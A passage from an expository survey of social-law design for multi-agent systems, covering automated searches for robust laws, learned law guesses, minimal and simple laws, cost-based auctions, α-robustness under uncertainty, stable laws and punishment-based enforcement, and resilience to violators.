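The researchers ran each method in two variants on 91 problems. The table gives the results for the simpler variant, and its averages cover the six problems for which every method found a law.

| Search method | Problems settled, out of 91 | Average time (seconds) | Average number of forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 11 | 394 | 3.2 |
| Depth-first | 16 | 281 | 24.5 |
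| Guided by planner effort | 9 | 155 | 6.7 |
| Guided by past counterexamples | 18 | 148 | 16.2 |

Together, the methods settled 22 problems, fewer than a quarter of the total. For four of these, all about taxis, the program proved that no robust law of this kind exists. In such cases, a designer would have to try waiting conditions, or agents that choose plans to avoid blocking each other's goals.

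Planner effort was a poor guide. The researchers suggest that banning a helpful, harmless action also makes the planner work harder, without preventing any conflict.

The searches that settled the most problems tended to produce longer laws. In one problem about planes, breadth-first search took 1,029 seconds to find a law forbidding four actions. Depth-first search took about 550 seconds, but its law forbade 45. In another, depth-first search was slower than breadth-first search and forbade 48 actions when four would have been enough. All of these laws are robust, but the longer ones forbid many actions that agents could safely have used.

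On the 22 problems it settled, the program generated 51,965 laws, of which only 82 passed the test for robustness. About 35% were too strict, because they left at least one agent unable to reach its goal. The planner found that almost all the rest were too loose and allowed a conflict. The planners could not settle one case. The results illustrate how few laws avoid both extremes in Moses and Tennenholtz's golden mean problem.

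### Guessing a law from earlier examples

Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2021), in *Learning-based Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, trained a neural network to guess laws for new problems, much as a person who has written laws for several small warehouses can make a good guess at one for a larger warehouse. They represented each planning problem as a graph, with points for the facts, actions and agents and lines for the connections between them. The network learned from problems with known laws, then scored each action in a new problem by how likely it was to need a ban.

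The network can miss a conflict or forbid an action that an agent needs, so its guess is only a starting point. A program first removes bans until every agent can reach its goal alone, trying to keep the bans with the highest scores. It then runs the search from 2020, using the scores to decide what to forbid next. The search can start from either the corrected guess or the empty law, so a bad guess cannot make it miss a robust law.

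With 64 training examples, the best version settled 32 of 80 problems, compared with 16 for the best search from 2020. A version that used the scores but always started from the empty law settled 27. In three of the four kinds of problem, four training examples were enough to beat the older method. The exception was the taxi problems, of which every version settled four. The training laws came from programs the researchers wrote to stand in for a human expert, and some of the laws contained mistakes.

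Starting from a guess made the search faster but the laws much longer. On the 20 problems that all the new versions settled, the fastest version took 117 seconds on average with the guess and 320 without it. The average number of forbidden actions rose from 10.5 to 53.6 with the guess, and in the largest problem about planes the number rose from 18 to 153. The search only adds bans, so any unnecessary ones in the guess remain in the final law. A designer could try to shorten the law by lifting bans one at a time and repeating the test.

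The number of bans is only a rough measure of how much a law restricts the agents. Nir and colleagues give an example with two rovers, one of which has to collect the only rock sample at a site. One possible law forbids the other rover to collect the sample, and another forbids it to drive to the site. Both laws are robust and contain a single ban, but the driving ban also stops the rover from doing anything else at the site.

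### Actions that take time

In the original test, actions happen instantly and one at a time. But real robots move simultaneously, and a condition that was true when an action began can become false before it ends. *Automated Verification of Social Laws for Continuous Time Multi-Robot Systems* (Nir and Karpas, 2019) adapts the translation to actions with durations. Some of these actions have conditions that must stay true throughout, and the planner also looks for cases where another agent makes such a condition false before the action ends.

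The researchers tried the method on two real robots that cleaned the squares of a grid. The planner took less than three seconds to find that one robot could try to enter a square the other was occupying. They then made the robots wait for a square to become free, and in under a second the planner found a deadlock in which each waited for the other's square. Finally, they gave each robot its own territory. They suspected that this law was robust, but the planner could not prove it within 30 minutes.

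Another of their examples closely resembles the screwdriver case. Two agents share one cup, which stands on a table, and each has to take it, fill it and drink. With no law, both reach for the cup and one fails. If the law makes them wait for the cup, the first agent can drink and keep it, so the second waits forever. The researchers therefore required each agent to leave the cup on the table at the end.

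To their surprise, this law also failed. The first agent could drink, refill the cup and put it back full, and the second agent's plan to fill it would then fail. Refilling doesn't help the first agent, but a valid plan may include it because it doesn't interfere with that agent's goal. The researchers added a rule that agents must return the cup empty, which made the law robust. The planner had found each of the earlier conflicts in less than 0.15 seconds, but it could not prove that the final law had none. Nir and Karpas suspect this is because agents can undo and repeat their actions, which allows plans of unlimited length.

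The planner proved only one of their laws robust, which took under a second. That law was for another road junction, where four cars approached from different directions and each had to wait until no car was crossing its path. Waiting is enough here because a car crosses in a single action, so it cannot stop halfway as cars could in the earlier model.

The same pattern appeared in delivery problems. The researchers first assigned each truck to a driver, and the planner found that drivers could still take each other's packages. When the researchers assigned the packages to drivers as well, the planner found no conflict within 30 minutes, but it could not prove that there was none.

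### Quantities and changes of plan

Many environments also involve quantities, such as fuel or money. A law that uses numbers can be far more compact than one written only with true-or-false facts. But planning with numbers is *undecidable*, so no program can determine for every such law whether it is robust. In the 2023 experiments by Nir and colleagues, planners still found counterexamples fairly quickly when a law had a gap, and they proved some laws robust. For other laws, the researchers could write a proof by hand but the planners could not find one, because the quantities allowed infinitely many states.

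The newer translation by Tuisov and colleagues also handles quantities. Using it, a planner found conflicts in 32 numeric problems that had no law. It also proved robustness in 14 problems that had one, nine of which involved planes that use fuel.

All these tests assume that agents never change their plans, except to wait. A robot that finds the screwdriver missing might look for another one or do a different job first. Tuisov and Karpas (2020), in *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents*, extended the test to agents that can revise their plans. Such agents can recover from some conflicts, but they can also fall into *livelock*, an endless loop in which they react to each other and make no progress. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side are in a livelock until one stands still.

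When actions have uncertain results, Fernandez and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much of its expected reward each agent is guaranteed to keep.

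## Choosing between laws: restriction, cost and guaranteed benefit

Several different laws often prevent the same conflict. For the same plane problem, Nir and colleagues found one robust law with four bans and another with 45. On the two-by-two grid, a law that permits only anticlockwise moves works as well as the clockwise one. Researchers have proposed that a designer choose the workable law that forbids the least, is easiest to follow, changes the least about how things already work, or leaves the agents with the most reward.

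### Forbidding no more than necessary

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law *minimal* if lifting any one or more of its bans would make it no longer useful. A less restrictive law leaves agents more legal options, so they are more likely to have a suitable one if their goals or abilities change in ways the designer did not foresee. It may also be easier to enforce.

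Their example is an assembly line where robots move between stations arranged in a ring. At each step, a robot can move one station clockwise or counterclockwise, or stay put. It can see whether other robots occupy the two stations ahead of it and the two behind. Two robots must never be at the same station, and every robot must be able to reach every station.

A law that makes all robots move clockwise at every step achieves this, but it gives a robot no choice even when nobody is near. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz replace it with two rules:

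1. A robot may not stay put if another robot is at the station directly behind it.
2. A robot may move back only if both stations behind it are free.

When one robot is directly behind another, the robot in front must move clockwise so that the follower can safely take its place. If the follower is two stations behind, the robot in front may stay where it is but must not move back, because both robots might then enter the station between them. Moving clockwise is always legal, so every robot can still reach every station.

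This law is minimal. Relaxing the first rule would let a robot stay put while its follower drove into it, and relaxing the second would let two robots meet at the station between them. Forbidding some clockwise moves could prevent these collisions, but the new law would not count as less restrictive because it would contain a ban that the old one lacks.

Two laws can each forbid something that the other permits, so an environment may have several minimal laws. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, give an example in which three factories must each discharge waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three do so on the same day. A law could assign each factory its own day, which takes six bans. But banning one factory from discharging each day is enough, for instance the first on day 1, the second on day 2 and the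 third on day 3. This law has only three bans, and each factory can choose between two days.

In their model, a law only has to prevent the bad outcome. Three bans on the first factory alone would therefore also be enough, but that factory could then never discharge its waste. Such a law is not useful in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense, because one agent can no longer reach its goal. A designer who only counts bans would still rate the two laws equally.

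A single ban can be enough if the designer only wants someone to be responsible whenever the fish die. Suppose the law forbids the first factory to discharge on day 1. The second and third factories can then each protect the fish by choosing day 1, whatever the other does. If the fish die, either the first factory broke the law or the other two failed to take a safe option. Shi and Naumov call such laws *gap-free*. These laws leave the factories more room to negotiate a schedule, but the factories can kill the fish without breaking the law.

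### Removing unnecessary bans is hard

The obvious way to shorten a law is to lift one ban and check whether the law is still useful. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that this single check is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. Suppose lifting the ban lets one agent change the environment in any of several ways, and the other agent cannot tell which. It is already hard to find a plan for the other agent that works in every case, and the agent may have to experiment to learn which case it is in.

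The task is easier if the law only has to protect a known plan for each agent. At each step of the first agent's plan, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's algorithm checks every action open to the second agent and forbids only those that would force the first agent off its plan. It then does the same with the roles reversed. This produces a minimal law in polynomial time.

Shi and Naumov proved that finding a law with as few bans as possible is NP-hard even if all agents act only once, simultaneously. In their model, each bad outcome is a combination of actions, and the law has to forbid at least one action from every such combination. Nir and colleagues used the same requirement to narrow their search. Computer scientists have worked for decades on finding the smallest such set of bans, and they have fast methods that find a good approximation. One method repeatedly bans the action that appears in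 the most bad outcomes still possible.

### Laws that are easy to follow

A minimal law can be hard for agents to follow. The two rules for the ring only work if robots can see what is behind them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this to overtaking on a two-lane country road. Drivers could be allowed to overtake when nobody is coming the other way, but at night, with unreliable headlights, they may not be able to tell. A complete ban is more restrictive, but drivers can follow it without seeing far ahead.

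Fitoussi and Tennenholtz measure simplicity by the situations that an agent has to tell apart. If a law permits exactly the same actions in two situations, the agent does not need to distinguish them. One useful law is *simpler* than another if it merges situations that the other law keeps apart, and it is *simple* if no useful law is simpler. The two laws for the ring differ as follows:

| What is behind the robot | Clockwise-only law permits | Minimal law permits |
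|---|---|---|
| A robot at the nearest station | clockwise | clockwise |
| A robot at the second station only | clockwise | clockwise, stay |
| No robot at either station | clockwise | clockwise, stay, back |

The clockwise-only law is simple, since a robot can follow it without any sensors, but no law for the ring is both simple and minimal. A law that distinguishes between situations is not simple, because a designer can simplify it by replacing it with the clockwise-only law. A law that makes no distinctions must permit the same actions everywhere. If it permits more than one action, robots can collide. If it permits only one, it is not minimal, because the designer can relax it for robots with nobody nearby.

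Fitoussi and Tennenholtz did find a law that is both minimal and simple for robots on a square grid. It is a variant of the traffic law in which robots cross the whole grid diagonally and return along its edges. These robots know their own position but cannot sense each other, so the law cannot exempt a robot with nobody nearby.

A simpler law can also make trips longer. In another example, robots follow a winding path through the grid by driving forward, turning left and turning right. A designer can replace each left turn with three right turns, so the robots need only two actions. But turning left then takes three steps instead of one, and the robots must start far enough apart that none runs into another that is still turning.

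The simplest kind of law permits the same actions in every situation. Deciding whether an environment has a useful law of this kind is NP-hard, even for two agents with one goal each. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz found a fast method that works under two conditions. First, other agents may make an action fail, but they must not change its result in any other way. Second, the number of actions available in every situation must be at most about the logarithm of the number of states. With 16 such actions, there are only 65,536 sets of permitted actions, so a computer can test them all.

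### Changing as little as possible

A law usually applies to a system that is already running. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argue that people are more likely to accept a law that changes little about the system. They call a law *conservative* if it achieves the designer's objective with the smallest possible change, though change is difficult to measure.

In their example, an administrator lends a laptop to the director or to one of three teachers. The teachers can keep it, pass it to a colleague or return it, while the director can only keep it or return it. Suppose the designer wants to leave the director no choice about what to do with the laptop. One law could forbid the director to keep it, and another could forbid returning it. Each law removes one option, so the two are equally restrictive if we only count bans. Under the second law, however,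 nobody else can use the laptop once the director has it.

Ågotnes and colleagues therefore let the designer list *features* of the system that are worth keeping, and count how many of them a law destroys. Here, the features are that the laptop can always return to the administrator, always reach a teacher and always reach the director. The law against keeping the laptop preserves all three, and the law against returning it destroys the first two.

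The designer can also rank the features and judge each law by the most important feature it destroys. The designer would then prefer a law that destroys every minor feature to one that destroys a single major feature.

Counting bans can also exaggerate how much a law changes. If a law forbids the administrator to hand the laptop to one particular teacher, that teacher can still get it from a colleague. If it doesn't matter which teacher has the laptop, the ban changes nothing important.

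Finding a conservative law is NP-hard, like finding any law that meets the objective. The list of features, like a list of fragile objects for a robot to avoid, also does not protect anything the designer forgets to include.

### Putting a price on each ban

Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, weigh what a law achieves against what it costs the agents. The designer gives each law η a value v(η) and pays the agents for the options they lose. If the law forbids agent i a total of nᵢ actions, and each ban costs that agent cᵢ, the designer's profit is

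$$g(\eta) = v(\eta) - \sum_i c_i\, n_i$$

For example, suppose one law is worth 10 and contains four bans that cost 2 each, while another is worth 7 and contains one ban that also costs 2. The first law leaves a profit of 2 and the second a profit of 5, so the designer should choose the second even though it is worth less before costs.

Only the agents know their own costs, and they could exaggerate them to get more money. Wu and colleagues designed an auction in which each agent does best by reporting its costs truthfully. Finding the most profitable law is again NP-hard, but they expressed the problem as an integer linear program, a standard form for which industry already has powerful software.

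Their formula assumes that every ban costs a given agent the same. But in the case of the two rovers and the rock sample, a ban on driving to the site costs a rover more than a ban on collecting the sample. Wu and colleagues chose the assumption because agents may find it easier to estimate an average cost than the cost of each ban, and plan to study more general costs.

### The reward an agent can count on

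A designer can measure how much reward each agent still receives under the law instead of assigning a cost to each ban. This also works when actions have uncertain results, where a law that rules out every conflict may be too strict. Coen (2000), in *Non-Deterministic Social Laws*, objected that ordinary laws apply even when the probability of a conflict is acceptably small, and found in simulated traffic that laws could be more efficient if they took the agents' likely behaviour into account.

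Fernandez and colleagues start from an agent's single-agent projection, in which the other agents follow their default policy. The agent's *guaranteed utility*, written E, is the total discounted reward it can expect from its best policy in this projection. E is a benchmark for how well the agent could do if nobody interfered. Despite the name, E is not guaranteed, because the other agents will not actually keep to their default policy.

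They then let every agent carry out a policy that is optimal in its own projection. The environment is *α-robust*, for a number α between 0 and 1, if each agent i is still sure to receive an expected reward of at least

$$\alpha \cdot E_i$$

If α is 0.9, every agent loses at most 10% of its benchmark, and in return it never has to reason about what the others will do. As in the test for rational robustness, this guarantee assumes that all agents obey the law and pursue their own rewards.

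To compute the highest possible α, a program follows four steps:

1. It solves each agent's projection, which gives the benchmark Eᵢ and the value of every state.
2. For every state, it keeps only the actions that achieve the best value. If several actions are equally good, it keeps them all.
3. For each agent i, it finds the combination of these actions, across all agents, that gives agent i the lowest expected reward. This worst-case reward is Fᵢ.
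4. It divides Fᵢ by Eᵢ for each agent and takes the lowest result:

$$\alpha^* = \min_i \frac{F_i}{E_i}$$

In the third step, one imaginary controller chooses all the actions, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with agent i's rewards reversed in sign, not a game between the agents. For ten agents, the program must solve 20 Markov decision processes, one for each agent's projection and one for each agent's worst case.

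The worst case covers only the agents' choices, not chance. If an agent has two equally good routes, the program uses whichever is worse for agent i, but it still counts a 1% risk of an action failing as 1%.

### Swapping corners, worked by hand

On the two-by-two grid, blue starts in the northwest corner and red in the southeast, and they have to swap places. If red does nothing by default, it stays on blue's target. Blue's projection would then contain no way to reach the target without a collision, and E would be useless as a benchmark. In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues therefore start both agents outside the grid and have them "drop in" at their starting corners. An idle agent stays outside, so the other can plan on an empty grid.

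Suppose an agent earns 1 and leaves the grid when it reaches its target, moves never fail, and γ is 0.9. An agent on its own needs three steps, one to drop in and two to move. Discounting the reward by two steps gives E = 0.9² = 0.81 for both agents.

Waiting would only reduce the reward, so both agents drop in immediately, and each then has two equally good routes. The calculation assumes that each agent chooses a route while the grid is empty and keeps to it. An agent that replanned after dropping in would see the other agent occupying its target and, under the idle default, expect that agent never to leave.

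| | Red goes north | Red goes west |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue goes east** | collide in the northeast corner | both reach their targets |
| **Blue goes south** | both reach their targets | collide in the southwest corner |

In the worst case the agents collide and earn nothing, so F = 0 and α = 0. If each agent chose its route by tossing a coin, they would collide only half the time and earn 0.405 on average. A low α therefore means only that a bad result is possible, not that agents usually do badly.

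Under the clockwise law the agents never collide, and both earn 0.81. F now equals E, so α = 1. The agents lose no reward by following the law because the clockwise route is as short as the other one.

A law could also prevent the collision by making red wait outside for three steps. Blue will have left the grid by the time red enters, so both can choose either route. This law also has an α of 1, but red's reward comes three steps later and is worth only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

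| Law | Blue's E | Red's E | α | Blue is sure of | Red is sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clockwise moves only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Red waits three steps | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The two laws have the same α, but α alone is not enough to compare them. Each law changes both the risk of interference and the benchmark E, which is what an agent could earn alone while obeying that law. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a 10-mile-per-hour speed limit for self-driving cars, which would give a high α but make everyone late. They therefore compare laws by the product α · E, the amount that an agent can count on.

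### When rewards are costs

The definition of α assumes that all rewards are positive. In the experiments, however, rewards are negative. An agent loses 1 point for each step until it has left the grid and 100 points for a collision, and γ is 0.99. Leaving takes a separate step in this version, so an agent alone on the two-by-two grid pays for four steps:

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 \approx 3.94$$

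If the agents collide on their first move, and the collision penalty applies once, each pays

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 \times 100 = 100$$

Dividing the worst case by the benchmark, as the formula requires, gives about 25. With costs, a higher ratio means a worse result, so the lowest ratio would pick out the agent that suffers least. Fernandez and colleagues remark that a similar measure is possible when all rewards are costs. The natural one inverts the fraction, dividing the cost of acting alone by the worst-case cost. α is then 3.94/100, or about 0.04, without a law and 1 under the clockwise law.

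On this reading, α = 1 still means that the other agents cause no loss, and α = 0.5 means that they could double an agent's costs. The designer finds the highest cost an agent may incur by dividing the cost it would incur alone by α, instead of multiplying. A mixture of rewards and costs is harder to handle because the benchmark can be zero or have the opposite sign from the worst case.

### What happens when moves can fail

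Fernandez and colleagues tested their method with two agents on grids two cells wide and of varying length. In one layout, the agents drove side by side in the same direction, each in its own lane. In another, they drove in opposite directions in separate lanes. In a third, they swapped corners, with and without a clockwise law.

When moves never failed, both layouts with separate lanes had an α of 1 without any law, because each agent had only one best route. α was low when the agents had to swap corners, because each had to change lanes once and could do so in any column without lengthening its route. On a grid ten cells long, this gave each agent ten equally short routes. The clockwise law allowed each agent to change lanes only at the far end of the grid, which left one route and raised α to 1.

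In other runs, an agent that tried to move sometimes slipped into a different neighbouring cell, so it could end up in the other agent's path even if both had chosen compatible routes. With slipping, no layout kept an α of 1, with or without the clockwise law.

The researchers then gave agents a choice of speed. A fast move cost 1 point but could slip, while a slow move cost 2 and never did. A law that required everyone to go slowly removed the risk of slipping, but whether this was worth the price depended on the layout:

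| Layout | α if fast moves never slip | Effect of the slow law on worst-case cost if fast moves slip 20% or 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, separate lanes | 1 | none |
| Opposite directions, separate lanes | 1 | lower cost |
| Swapping corners, no other law | low | higher cost |
| Swapping corners, clockwise law | 1 | lower cost on short grids, higher on long ones |

The slow law helped most where a slip could put an agent in front of oncoming traffic. It did not help agents that swapped corners without the clockwise law, because they could still choose routes that collided. With the clockwise law, it helped only on short grids, probably because the extra cost of slow moves adds up over a longer trip. If fast moves never slipped, the slow law raised the cost of trips in every layout with no benefit.

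Fernandez and colleagues suggest a law that makes agents slow down only when another agent is near. This might prevent most of the collisions while slowing agents less often. In Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's terms, the law would be less restrictive but also less simple, since agents would have to detect each other.

### What the designer must know

To compute α, the designer needs to know every agent's rewards and the probability of each result of each action. The program also has to find all of an agent's optimal actions, because a route it overlooked could cause a collision. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, could handle larger problems, but it typically finds only one good policy.

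If the program has only approximate values, it can keep every action that might be optimal. This gives a lower bound on α, so it never makes a law look safer than it is, but the bound can be far too low. In the version of the corner swap with positive rewards, dropping in at once has a value of 0.81, and waiting one step first has a value of 0.73. If the estimates may be off by 0.05, waiting might be just as good, so the program keeps it. The worst-case controller can then make an agent wait outside forever, and the bound for the clockwise law drops from 1 to 0.

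The agents also have to plan almost perfectly. A robot that hesitates or takes a detour is no longer following an optimal policy, so the guarantee does not cover what happens next. Fernandez and colleagues say the designer could allow for a fixed amount of imperfection by also keeping actions that are slightly worse than optimal. This gives the worst-case controller more choices, so α can only stay the same or fall.

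Size is another limit, because the projection leaves out the other agents' choices but still includes their positions. On the 100-by-100 warehouse floor, two robots have about 100 million joint positions and three have about a trillion. Fernandez and colleagues tested only two agents, on much smaller grids. They have not yet built a program that searches for laws in uncertain environments. Such a program could use counterexamples, as the earlier searches did, but it would have to consider every action that might occur in the worst case, however rarely, so it could skip fewer laws.

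A designer who can compute all these numbers still has to decide who should benefit. If red waits for three steps, blue is guaranteed 0.81 and red 0.59. If blue waits instead, the numbers are reversed. Both laws have an α of 1 and the same total reward, but each agent would prefer the law that makes the other wait. The clockwise law avoids the dispute here, but a corridor with room for only one robot at a time has no such solution. Fernandez and colleagues leave the designer to balance fairness against total benefit.

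## When agents have reason to break the law

The guarantees of useful and robust laws depend on compliance, and a designer cannot assume agents will comply when rival companies build them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore want rules to be stable, so that no company gains by building an agent that deviates from them. They consider stability especially important in open systems, where agents come and go and a newcomer may use a strategy nobody planned for.

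### A law that helps everyone and still tempts everyone

Each agent can have a reason to break a law that benefits them all. In an example from *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007), two agents share something that only one can hold at a time, such as a screwdriver. The holder can keep it or hand it over. A law forbids keeping it, so the agents pass it back and forth.

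The researchers rank eight goals for each agent, up to having the screwdriver all the time, and score each situation by the highest goal it guarantees. Without the law, both agents score 4, because each always has a chance of getting the screwdriver. With the law, both score 6, because each is certain to get it again and again. If only one agent obeys, the other scores 7, since it is sure to get the screwdriver back and may then keep it. The obedient agent stays on 4. The table shows how much the first and second agent gain compared with having no law:

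| | Second agent obeys | Second agent disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent obeys** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent disobeys** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Breaking the law raises an agent's gain from 2 to 3 if the other agent obeys, and does not reduce its gain if the other disobeys. Obedience is therefore not a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A computer can check in polynomial time whether obedience to a given law is an equilibrium. Deciding whether an environment has any law for which it is, apart from one that forbids nothing, is NP-complete even for two agents.

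### Laws that cautious agents will keep

In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) looks for laws that agents have no reason to break. Each agent in the model is cautious and judges an action by the worst result it could have if the other agent obeys the law. This way of judging suits a company that has promised its client a certain result and earns money only for what it can guarantee.

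The designer sets a minimum payoff t. A law for two agents is *stable* if it meets three conditions:

1. Each agent has a legal action that guarantees it at least t, as long as the other agent obeys.
2. No forbidden action guarantees an agent more than its legal actions do.
3. Each agent's payoff is the same for every combination of legal actions.

In Tennenholtz's example, two agents can each invest in A, B, C or D, and the designer wants to guarantee both a payoff of 1. The following payoffs for one of the investors are a reconstruction that fits Tennenholtz's argument:

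| Investment | Payoff if the other picks A | Payoff if the other picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

For the other investor, C and D trade places.

A law that tells both investors to pick A is not stable. One investor knows that the other will pick A, so it can switch to D and earn 2. The same problem arises if the law assigns them any other pair of investments that pays both at least 1.

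A law that forbids only C and D is stable. The investor no longer knows whether the other agent will pick A or B, so C and D might each yield nothing, while A and B are certain to yield 1. The looser law is harder to exploit because it makes the agents less predictable. This is an unexpected reason to forbid no more than necessary, since social laws usually help by making agents more predictable.

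The argument depends on how the agents deal with risk. An investor who thinks the other has a 60% chance of picking A can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from D, and will break the law if it maximises its expected payoff. Tennenholtz shows that the law also holds for agents that minimise their greatest possible regret, the gap between what they earned and what they could have earned. That gap is at most 1 for A and B but can be 2 for C and D.

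Some environments have no stable law. Suppose one robot wants to work in the same aisle as a second robot, but the second wants to avoid the first. If a law assigns each robot an aisle, one of them will always prefer to switch. Permitting both aisles doesn't help if every combination gives a robot a different payoff, because the law then violates the third condition.

Finding a stable law is NP-complete in general, but it takes polynomial time if one agent's number of actions is at most about the logarithm of the other's. For example, if one agent has ten actions and the other has 1,024, a program can try all 1,024 subsets of the ten and work out the best matching restriction on the larger set for each.

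### Robots that punish offenders

Returning a shared tool takes a robot time whatever the other robots do, so cautious reasoning alone will not make it obey a law requiring returns. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a warehouse with this problem. A designer builds some of the robots and introduces traffic laws and a law that robots must return every tool to its storage area. Robots from other companies obey too, and the warehouse runs well. Then a new designer, under pressure from the bosses to improve performance, programs a robot to skip the returns. That robot saves time, but others fail at their tasks because tools are missing.

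The original designer cannot reprogram the newcomer but still controls some of the other robots. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose programming these robots to punish lawbreakers, in a way that everyone knows about and nobody can change. If the threat is strong enough, a company that wants the best performance will build a law-abiding robot, and the other robots will never have to punish it.

Their numerical example can stand for the warehouse. Robots meet in random pairs, and each robot's payoff depends on whether the two return their tools:

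| | Other robot returns tools | Other robot keeps tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot returns tools** | 2 | −10 |
| **Robot keeps tools** | 10 | −5 |

If everyone obeys, each robot earns 2 per meeting. An offender earns 10 from a law-abiding robot, but a punisher responds by keeping tools as well, which leaves the offender with −5 at best. If a share q of the other robots are punishers, the offender can expect

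$$10(1-q) - 5q = 10 - 15q$$

This is less than 2 only if q is greater than 8/15, or about 53%. If a newcomer joined 15 other robots and eight of them were punishers, it would do equally well by breaking the law or obeying it. With nine punishers, it would expect only 1 per meeting from breaking the law and would do better by obeying.

In general, let e be the payoff under the law, b the most an offender can earn from a law-abiding agent, and d the most it can earn from a punisher, each averaged over the roles an agent may have in a meeting. The threat is sufficient exactly when

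$$q > \frac{b - e}{b - d}$$

The designer can use fewer punishers if the punishment is harsher. If a punisher could reduce an offender's payoff to −70, just over 10% of the other robots would be enough. To find the harshest punishment, the designer looks for the behaviour that leaves an offender with the lowest payoff even when the offender responds as well as it can.

The choice of law also affects how many punishers are needed. Suppose two robots that both show restraint earn 0 each instead of 2. Another law could then let one robot, chosen at random, gain 10 while the other loses 10, so each still averages 0. Punishers must make up more than two thirds of the other robots to enforce restraint by both, but only a little over one third to enforce the lopsided law, because robots gain less by breaking it. The favoured robot already has the highest payoff, and the other can only cut its loss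 from 10 to 5.

These results assume that punishers can observe offences or learn of them, that agents meet at random, and that offenders neither work together nor profit from meeting each other. Punishers are also harder to program, since they have to detect violations and change their own behaviour in response. In a real warehouse, a robot that holds on to tools to punish an offender may also deprive law-abiding robots of them.

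### How many violations a law can survive

Threats deter only agents that know the law and weigh the consequences. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge point out that an agent may have missed the message announcing the law, or may be a computer virus. In a large network, violations can be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose across national borders. The researchers therefore ask how much disobedience a law can withstand and still be effective.

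They describe the environment as a set of states connected by transitions, each caused by one agent. A *normative system*, their term for a social law, is a set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one legal way out of every state. If only some agents obey, a computer deletes only those agents' forbidden transitions and checks whether the designer's objective still holds.

In their example, a conference has a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four agents take turns to pick up or release equipment:

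- Agent a needs the printer and a PC.
- Agent b needs the printer and a scanner.
- Agent c needs a scanner and a PC.
- Agent d needs only a scanner.

All agents obey basic rules that prevent them from taking equipment they don't need or two items of the same kind. The law in question requires an agent that has everything it needs to release it all on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to get everything it needs again and again.

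If agent a breaks the law, it can keep the printer forever, and agent b will never be able to work. Agent b could do the same to a, so the law works only if both comply. The law still works if only one of c and d breaks it, but not if both do, because together they could keep the two scanners.

The *resilience* of a law is the largest number *k* such that any *k* agents can disobey without defeating the objective. In this room it is zero, because the wrong agent can defeat the objective by disobeying alone. If agent a leaves, the resilience rises to one, because any one of the other three can disobey without defeating the objective. If all four agents are present but each needs only a PC, the resilience is two, because two agents can keep a PC each while the others share the third.

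In the house with one screwdriver, a law about returning it also has zero resilience. The PC example suggests that adding screwdrivers could fix this without punishment. With k + 1 screwdrivers, the tenants could tolerate k robots that each take only one and never return it.

Ågotnes and colleagues also call a law *k-robust* if it works whenever at least k agents obey and fails whenever fewer do. Karpas and colleagues test a different kind of robustness, which assumes that every agent obeys. Once agent a has left the computer room, the law is 2-robust. With all four agents, it isn't k-robust for any k, because three obedient agents are sometimes enough and sometimes not.

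How hard it is to check these properties depends on the question:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the law sure to work if a given group obeys? | co-NP-complete |
| The same, if the objective must hold in every possible future | polynomial time |
| Does the law work whenever at least k agents obey? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a law that is sure to work if a given group obeys? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

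A "no" answer to a *co-NP-complete* problem is easy to confirm, in this case by naming one set of obedient agents with which the law fails. Confirming a "yes" may require checking every set. If the objective is that something must remain possible, a law can fail because more agents obey it, since each additional obedient agent removes some possibilities. This cannot happen when the objective must hold in every possible future, so checking one set is enough. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are thought to be harder still, because a program must find a law and also check that it works for every relevant set of agents.

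For objectives of the easier kind, a program can feasibly check whether a law tolerates a small number of violators. Testing whether a law for 30 agents still works if any three agents break it means checking 4,060 groups. For 15 violators, the number of groups rises to about 155 million.

Resilience treats every violation as equally bad, although returning a tool late does less harm than never returning it. *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems* proposes a method that grades violations by severity and allows for duties to repair the damage.

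### Paying agents to accept a law

A designer with money can compensate agents for obeying. The auction by Wu and colleagues does this, and it gives agents no reason to exaggerate how much they would lose from a ban.

In the researchers' example, two agents write data to a shared storage device and must never do so at the same time. A ban costs one agent 10 and the other 15. The designer assigns a value to each desirable property, such as 30 for never having both agents write at once. Three of the possible laws compare as follows:

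| Law | Value | Cost to the agents | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other controls the storage | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| The same, and the agent in control must write immediately | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The law with two bans is the most profitable. If the designer paid whatever costs the agents reported, the agent with a cost of 10 could report 20. The designer would still choose the same law and would pay that agent twice its real cost.

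Wu and colleagues prevent this by paying an agent, for each ban, the highest cost it could have reported without losing that ban, so the amount doesn't depend on the cost it actually reported. When comparing laws, the designer also adds a margin to the reported costs, based on how likely different costs are. This makes the designer quicker to give up an expensive law, which keeps the payments down.

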